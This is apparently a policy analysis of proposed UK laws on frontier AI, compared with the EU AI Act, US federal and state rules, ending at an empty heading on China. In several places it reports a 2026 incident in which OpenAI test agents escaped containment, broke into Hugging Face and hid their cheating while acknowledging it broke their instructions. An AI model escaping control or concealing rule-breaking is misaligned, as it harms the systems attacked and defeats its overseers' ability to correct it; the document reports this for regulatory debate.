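The bill began in the Commons and took more than one parliamentary session. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the Commons committee had finished its work by late February 2026 and that the government reintroduced the bill on 14 May. MPs completed the main Commons stages on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted 255 to 77 against making the government publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology.

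The Lords had the bill from June, but Smith complained that the government had tabled the AI clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Monday 26 October as probably the only real chance to examine it. Peers added the clause, and MPs also debated it in November, though only briefly for a power that ministers struggled to give examples of.

The bill was close to passing in early December but was not yet law. IBTimes UK reported that on 30 November ministers were still planning another amendment, to require a review of whether the new rules should cover government services. Under the bill as it stood, a power station would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours, but the Department for Work and Pensions, which was then dealing with a cyber attack, would not.

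## What would the proposed UK laws on frontier AI require?

Five proposals from outside the government would put routine duties on frontier developers, which the CSR Bill does not. Two are drafted bills: Alex Sobel's ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) and Lord Holmes's bill for the whole economy. The other three are recommendations from two parliamentary committees and a think tank. These recommendations look tidier than the bills, partly because nobody has yet drafted them as legislation.

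### The business committee's regulator

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth* in November 2026, after hearing from developers and their former employees. It had also called AISI to give evidence on 13 October. Its chairman, Liam Byrne, said at the time that public concern about badly governed AI had "multiplied" within a week, according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*.

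Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, though each still judges its own models by its own thresholds, according to a summary of the report by the Society for Computers & Law. Former employees said that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to fill ten gaps. Five concern the period before a model's public release. The state has no statutory access to models, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment are too weak. The law does not require independently scrutinised safety assessments for high-risk systems, and no public body can halt unsafe development or deployment. Three concern the period after release. Reporting of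 incidents and near misses is not compulsory, routes to compensation are poor, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Finally, unacceptable harm is undefined, and safeguards are weak for models whose release cannot be reversed.

A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the law. It could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service if its risks proved uncontrollable. Developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. They would also have to reassess a model if its abilities, safeguards or uses changed materially.

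The committee would let ministers decide what risks society should accept, so developers cannot yet tell which of their models the law would cover. This flexibility is reasonable because AI outgrows fixed thresholds so quickly. But it leaves the hardest decision to regulations that nobody has drafted, and a future minister could set the threshold so high that the regulator would have little to do.

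The committee would address the shortage of experts by having AISI supply the technical evidence and the new regulator enforce the requirements. The regulator would still need some scientists of its own.

Some of its decisions would be wrong. If it paused a safe training run, expensive chips would stand idle and a rival might catch up, but the developer could start again. If it allowed the release of a dangerous open-weight model, nobody could take the model back. This is a good reason to require less evidence for delaying an open release than for stopping research. The committee also says firms are entitled to know how to challenge a decision. Appeals would have to be quick, because a ruling a year later is of little use to a company whose model goes out of date in six months.

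The regulator could stop American developers from deploying a model in Britain, but not from training it in California. The committee accepts that Britain also needs international cooperation, but insists that seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

### Sobel's ban on superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

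A bill in the US Congress that would also ban ASI defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure that officials would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. For Britain, an earlier ControlAI brief proposed that AISI should become a regulator and license developers whose models exceeded certain thresholds of computing power and general intelligence.

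The British bill instead defines ASI by its effect. In ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, ASI is an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill as introduced has the same definition, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

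This definition will not become outdated as a numerical threshold would, and a developer could not avoid it by training a dangerous model more efficiently. But someone has to judge in advance what a system can do, and no existing test could settle that. The wording is also broader than the usual idea of superintelligence. An agent that broke into government systems faster than officials could respond might qualify even if it were worse than people at most other tasks.

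ControlAI's draft therefore also controls the "precursors" of ASI, most of which are easier to observe.

| Precursor | What the draft covers | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI, plus anything ministers add | Suppliers that the Home Secretary designates must record who uses it, how much they use and, if known, why |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers must take precautions against material improvements |
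| Accelerants | AI systems that carry out AI research with little human approval | Nobody may do this intentionally |

Monitoring computing power is the most practical of these controls, because training a frontier model still takes a very large data centre. Lord Rees, the astronomer, told the Lords in June that nuclear inspection works because building a bomb takes large, conspicuous facilities. He thought AI harder to control, since a rogue programmer needs no such facility (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His point applies to somebody misusing an existing model rather than training a frontier one.

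An individual who developed ASI, intentionally or recklessly, could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and would normally order the model's destruction. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. Anyone partly responsible for a company's offence would also be guilty of it, unless they could show that they had not intended it, could not reasonably have known about it and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

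The Home Secretary would enforce the law but could delegate the work to another public body. Inspectors could enter a developer's premises and make it hand over records. They could also test its models without the developer watching, so that it could not train the next model to pass the test. If the Home Secretary reasonably believed somebody was breaking the law in a way that might contribute to ASI, they could suspend the work by notice. An emergency direction could stop even lawful work for up to six months at a time if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level.

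The draft's rules on precursor skills would affect far more than superintelligence. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too, so almost every new frontier model would bring a material improvement in a precursor skill. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding these skills, and look for other abilities that might carry over into them.

The draft requires these precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and ministers would have to explain to Parliament why each was needed and review the explanation at least every six months. A separate offence has no such limits. It covers work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill, and good intentions are no defence. A British security company that trained an AI agent to break into computers unaided, to help customers find weaknesses in their own systems, might be committing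 a crime that carries a life sentence.

Sobel argues that the opposite mistake would be much worse. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he wrote that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. He also cited Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, who thinks the best plan is not to build one yet. If Sobel is right, a country should accept many unnecessary restrictions to avoid a single failure. Even so, a narrower offence with an exception for defensive research would weaken the ban only slightly.

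The government is less certain about the danger. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in November 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but that ministers had to take the possibility seriously.

The ban would apply only to activities in the UK, but work would count as British under the draft if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps took place there. It could cover researchers at Google DeepMind in London even if the chips they used were in America. A company could avoid the law by moving the whole project abroad. Supporters see the ban as a first step. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a defence think tank, argued that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. ControlAI's draft would require ministers to seek an international agreement on one and to hold at least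 two ministerial meetings a year about it. Sobel concedes that his bill may not deliver an agreement by itself.

Sobel's bill has little chance of passing. More than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but they would not necessarily all vote for this ban. Mondaq gave Friday 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading, its first full debate, but thought it unlikely to get much further without government support. Even with a date set, a debate was not guaranteed, because MPs consider private members' bills on only a few Fridays a year. When time runs out, a single objection is enough to stop a bill from advancing that day. The bill had not become law by early December. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness of an issue.

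### Lord Holmes's bill for every sector

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, is more concerned with the AI that people already encounter at work or when they deal with the state. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, and the Lords passed it in May 2024. The general election stopped it from going further, and he reintroduced it in March 2025.

Holmes's bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and accredit independent auditors. Every business that develops, deploys or uses AI would need an AI officer responsible for its safe and fair use, and would have to let accredited auditors examine its systems. Anyone training a model would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data they used and confirm that they had consent to use it. Suppliers would have to label products that involve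 AI. Most of the detail, including any offences and fines, would come later in regulations.

On 4 June 2026 peers debated the case for such a law for an hour. The debate was not a stage of the bill, so they did not vote on it. Holmes told them that employers' AI systems were rejecting young people for jobs without their knowledge, and that those who did find out had little redress. He wanted the same principles to apply wherever people encountered AI. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, agreed, because lawyers using AI face the same questions about confidentiality, bias and transparency as everybody else.

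Several Conservatives disagreed, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Young of Acton argued that red tape would give large companies with compliance departments an advantage over small ones. The bill is open to that objection, because a hairdresser who uses a chatbot to take bookings would need an AI officer unless the regulations made an exception. Holmes answered the general argument about red tape by saying that good regulation can help an industry grow, and gave the telecoms rules of some decades ago as an example. Lord Harper preferred a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, with no new regulator.

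Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government, said that sector regulators understood the risks in their own fields. In January the government had asked 19 of them to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. Holmes asked her what happened in a field that had no competent regulator. The government's approach is weakest in such fields, which include frontier development.

But Holmes's bill would do little about frontier development. It defines AI broadly enough to clearly include frontier models, yet it gives the Authority no express power to inspect a model before release or to stop its release. The record of training data could be useful to an author or a newspaper, but it would be little help in judging whether a model could hack a hospital.

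Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted to slow down and think first, and proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock chaired in the 1980s, which led to Britain's law on embryo research. She warned that doing nothing would repeat the history of social media, where calls for a ban came after much of the harm. The Warnock model produced a lasting law on a divisive subject, but Parliament passed it six years after the committee reported, and few of today's frontier models will still be in use in six years.

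### The human rights committee's bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, also wants a law covering every sector, but with rules that depend on a system's risk. Its report of 14 September 2026 started from discrimination, privacy, and the difficulty of challenging a decision when people do not know that AI was involved. It also raised the danger of systems escaping human control, citing OpenAI's July breach, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

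The committee's bill would impose few requirements on low-risk AI systems and stricter ones on higher-risk systems. It would ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation and inappropriate profiling, with a public consultation on the details. Everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. This duty would depend on an organisation's role and the seriousness of the risk, so a frontier developer would have more to do than a council that bought its model. Organisations would also have to tell people when an AI system that could significantly affect them was in use.

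A single oversight body would enforce these rules. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported that the body could write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and impose sanctions. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which can also do great good or great damage and have their own regulator. Her comparison supports checks before release better than it supports a single AI regulator, because a medicines regulator does not also supervise recruitment agencies and the police, as this body would.

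The existing regulators told the committee in February that they would rather have a body to coordinate them. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, they said the Equality Act already covered discrimination by AI and that they mainly lacked money and staff. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said the long freeze on its budget amounted to a 35% cut. The regulators have a strong case on discrimination, although they have an obvious interest in keeping their responsibilities. That case does not extend to frontier development, since they acknowledged that they could not approve or refuse a new AI product.

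The standard of "unacceptable risk to human rights" is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A regulator can ask whether hiring software discriminates against women, but a developer testing a new frontier model does not yet know who will use it or for what, and would need much more specific instructions. Codes that were too strict could delay useful products across the economy, whereas a mistake in a narrower frontier law would affect a few large companies. LBC quoted Sobel as saying that rules should be proportionate and target the greatest risks.

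### The Tony Blair Institute's narrow design

The Tony Blair Institute proposed the lightest of the five laws in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, published in September 2024, when Labour was still preparing a bill. The paper's contributors included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and policy directors from Microsoft and Meta, as well as academics and research groups, though they did not necessarily endorse every point.

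At first, the law would cover only well-resourced developers of highly capable models. It would require them to manage risks and report to the authorities, in line with promises they had already made at Seoul. But the Institute advised against copying the Seoul text into an Act, because some of it would not work as law.

It also proposed keeping technical thresholds out of the Act. It criticised thresholds based on computing power and on the cost of training, including the $100 million figure in a Californian bill of the time. Computing power does not directly measure danger, training costs may fall, and somebody could build a small model for a harmful purpose. Officials would instead combine several measures and update them. This would give developers a clearer test than Sobel's definition, but only once officials had chosen the measures.

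AISI would gain legal independence, monitor compliance and publish its findings. It would not enforce the law, because the Institute thought that doing so would lose AISI the trust of developers. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcement, and a new one might be set up later. In the meantime, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence. This would avoid the delay of setting up a regulator, but the Institute warned that it could make enforcement political. A minister seeking investment from an American company, for example, would find it hard to fine that company.

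Before he tried to strengthen AISI through the CSR Bill, Lord Tarassenko had a smaller bill of his own to make it independent. That bill would have let AISI assess models before and after release and advise both ministers and Parliament, but it was unsuccessful in the ballot for parliamentary time. He told peers in June that a future government could repurpose or close AISI overnight.

The Institute wrote that slowing a model's deployment only in the UK would do little for safety, and that fines have a limited effect on companies. Its paper mentioned other possible penalties, such as denying a developer government contracts or access to UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. It also suggested that the UK accept safety tests from other countries that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, so that developers would not have to repeat them. Much of the plan for cooperation relied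 on an American executive order that President Trump revoked four months later.

Critics thought a frontier law would not address most of the harm AI was already doing. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness objected that the government's planned bill concerned "tomorrow's models, not today's" and would do nothing about systems such as ChatGPT. The Institute replied that other legislation should deal with those harms, on a published timetable. The government produced neither the frontier bill nor the timetable.

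The 2024 paper also justified its light approach by saying that frontier systems then posed only limited risks to cyber security and national security. AISI's later tests and the break-ins of 2026 have made that judgement out of date. The design could still work, because officials could tighten the requirements without a new Act, but its penalties now look weak given the danger.

### The Hugging Face breach under each proposal

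The July 2026 breach is a useful test of these proposals because it began inside a developer and involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that it broke their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The table assumes that OpenAI ran its test in Britain with each proposal already in force.

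| Proposal | Duty before the breach | Who would have had to report it | What the state could have ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business committee | Controls on internal testing and containment | OpenAI, including near misses | A pause in testing, and independent checks |
| Sobel's bill | Precautions against improving hacking skills; possibly a ban on the work itself | The supplier of the computing power, if it suspected an offence | An inspection, a suspension, or an emergency direction |
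| Holmes's bill | An AI officer, outside audits and a general principle of thorough testing | Nobody | Penalties, if regulations created them |
| Human rights committee | Due diligence on risks to human rights | Depends on the new body's codes | Sanctions |
| Tony Blair Institute | Binding risk management | OpenAI, if the rules covered internal tests | Penalties from ministers |
| CSR Bill | None for OpenAI | Nobody, unless the breach hit a regulated service | Possibly information, if it hit an essential service |

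The business committee's proposal fits the case best. A duty to report near misses could have covered the warning signs in May, but a company cannot report a danger it has not recognised. The duty would work only if it were combined with the committee's controls on testing and a regulator checked whether the developer was monitoring its agents properly.

Sobel's bill has the heaviest penalties, but ControlAI's draft of it does not expressly require developers to report incidents. So that fear of prosecution does not keep companies silent, the draft would require ministers to set up a scheme to protect those that report accidents. A company would qualify only if it could show that it had taken the prescribed precautions, so careless developers, whose incidents the state would most need to know about, would have the strongest reason not to report them.

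OpenAI is an American company and presumably ran the real test outside Britain. If so, the test would not have been an offence under ControlAI's draft. The business committee's regulator could have blocked OpenAI's products in Britain, but banning the prototype's release would have had no effect because OpenAI had no plans to release it. The regulator's best option would have been to allow OpenAI to sell its other models in Britain only if it provided evidence about its internal tests. OpenAI would then have had to either open its laboratory to British officials or give up its British customers.

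## How do the EU, the United States and China regulate frontier AI?

The European Union has a binding law on frontier models and an office to enforce it. The United States has no such federal law, but California has one, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The federal government relies mostly on voluntary testing, although in June 2026 it used export controls to force a model off the market. China makes companies get approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, mainly to control what the chatbot says.

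### How the EU decides which models to cover

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. Any developer that offers one in the EU must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those capable enough that a failure or misuse could do serious harm across the EU.

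The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. The usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

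6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. The same model can therefore face the EU's heavier rules but none of California's frontier rules. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 29 days but would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶.

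The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before the model exists, and so earlier than any test of the model's abilities. Under the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

But computing power is only a rough guide to a model's ability. DeepSeek's V3, released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold, yet V3 competed with the leading American models of the time. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose one.

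### What the AI Act requires

Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

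The Act does not set out in detail how to do any of this, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Following the Code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that does not follow it has to show compliance some other way.

The Code's safety chapter resembles the Seoul commitments but adds details they left out. Every developer must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The developer must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, followed by a report on each model, normally by the time of release. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

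The Code sets deadlines for incident reports too. A developer has two days to file a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five if the model is involved in a serious cyber security breach. After recording the Medicare breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency. If the portal had been in Europe and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office more than three weeks earlier.

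OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no large Chinese developer. The Act applies to all these companies if they offer their models in the EU, whether or not they signed.

### The first test of the EU's powers

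Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to face these powers. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, convened the Act's panel of scientific experts, whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them had affected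 European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. It received the replies on 24 November, as KultureGeek reported in *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December but may wait until January. Officially, the Commission has said only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

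The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the prototype that drove the Hugging Face attack was never meant for the market. Some lawyers think the Act cannot apply. Punto Informatico reported that a Commission official told the press the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

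This is a bold reading, because the exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and a developer does not do that when a model escapes. The Commission has two better arguments. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's exercise arguably became such a test once its agents reached the internet, although lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind. The second is that a developer that already sells a model in Europe must also assess the risks arising from that model's development. This is closer to the case that Bloomberg's sources described, in which the incidents would count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

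The companies may also contest any fine for the spring and summer, when the break-ins happened, because the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Politics could slow the case too, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

The Commission has already obtained answers that no British body could have demanded. If it wins, the AI Act will cover at least some internal testing, which is where the worst incidents of 2026 began.

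### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must publish a report with each one they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

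SB 53 therefore makes the companies' own promises enforceable. If Anthropic ignored the framework on its website, it would be breaking Californian law. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

A developer can also comply with California's law by writing very little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, whose framework satisfies the law but describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. Bullock favours the law's light touch and sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match its competitors.

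New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), both laws now use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

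New York's rules differ mainly in speed, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every quarter under current guidance, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, a first fine could be at most 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

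New York has also set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a registration portal for large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and a state university centre that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the companies' frameworks. In November the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit for AI.

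Both states set a very high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so OpenAI might not have had to report the breach to California. The best argument that it did have to relies on a separate provision about models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but that provision applies only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

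New York is the more useful comparison for Britain because the leading American developers have their headquarters elsewhere. Its law covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which undermines the British government's claim that only the countries where developers train their models can regulate them. But New York has the advantage of American courts, and even so Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as a federal department could.

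Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and adds a requirement for independent audits. The developer pays the auditor, and the law requires only that the auditor be competent and follow generally accepted standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient, because Illinois has no express power to write more detailed rules.

### Washington's voluntary system

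The federal government chose voluntary testing after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May the American testing centre, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier ones, so all the main American developers except Meta were taking part. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often removed safeguards so that its testers could see the full extent of what a model could do. Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that Congress had not given the centre a permanent legal basis.

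President Trump then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, but the White House cancelled its signing in May because of worries about innovation and competition from China. The final order cut the period to 30 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence. Its director uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select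 those partners. The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

AISI's wait for new models in September fits this arrangement, in which the American government goes first and helps to choose who goes next.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the system works. In August, the White House said it had finished the detailed framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass them, but there is less reason to keep the procedure secret.

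On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order creating the voluntary system, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic to let foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. He describes this as a de facto licensing regime that relied on powers not designed for AI, may not have been lawful, and gave the company no proper process. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public in November.

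The episode shows that a government without an AI law can still stop a release if the developer is on its territory and the government is willing to interpret another of its powers broadly. But neither developers nor the public knew beforehand what would trigger such an order, and the company had no clear way to get it lifted.

The White House Accord of 29 September returned to voluntary commitments. Its six signatories included Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines are tight, but the companies will write the standards themselves. The standards must cover models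 that get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

The accord may still have legal effects. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a company breaking a public promise could face a claim for deceptive practices, or action by the financial regulator if it misled investors. The accord also suggests that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

### The FRONTIER Act

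The main safety bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go much further. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026, after publishing a much broader draft in June. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft.

Like the state laws, the bill starts at 10²⁶ operations, but it then adds duties according to a company's size. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tiers:

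| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
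| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also retain a licensed body to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending test is a sensible addition because a young company may spend billions on chips before it sells much, and the $500 million revenue test in California and New York would leave it out of the stricter tier.

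The licensed assessors would have access to a developer's unredacted records at any time. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk from a model would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A developer that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

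This would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would probably rule out another improvised order like the one in June, at least on those grounds. The summary also lists loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, so the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach more clearly than SB 53 does.

Two features are weaker. First, assessors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can calculate either with much confidence, and large profits could justify a great deal of danger. Second, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will fall below 10²⁶, and only a new Act could bring them back under the rules.

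In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Bullock found a similar weakness in the June draft. It protected employees who reported a breach of federal law but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law, and much of what worries people about frontier AI is legal.

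### The fight over state law

The main obstacle to a federal law has been disagreement over whether it should override state laws, known as preemption. The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will remove the states' rules and put little in their place.

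In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and an attempt to add one to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

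Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have frozen all state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, in return for federal duties on large developers and audits every six months. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the frozen laws would include a Californian law on disclosing training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because the freeze was so broad.

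The July bill is much narrower. It would override state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which it covers itself, but not state laws on how people use AI. Bullock had called a similar swap a very reasonable compromise.

The cost of complying with several state laws is one of the weaker arguments for a single federal law, because California and New York use the same thresholds and much of the same wording, and a company with $500 million in revenue can manage two reporting deadlines. A stronger argument is that only the federal government has the experts, classified information and legal reach to supervise these companies properly. But it has not yet used those advantages to write any binding rules, and overriding California's SB 53 before it does would reduce existing protection.

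The bill has progressed slowly. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

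If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A Democratic Congress may be keener on safety rules, but Trump can veto them until he leaves office in January 2029.

### China's approval system

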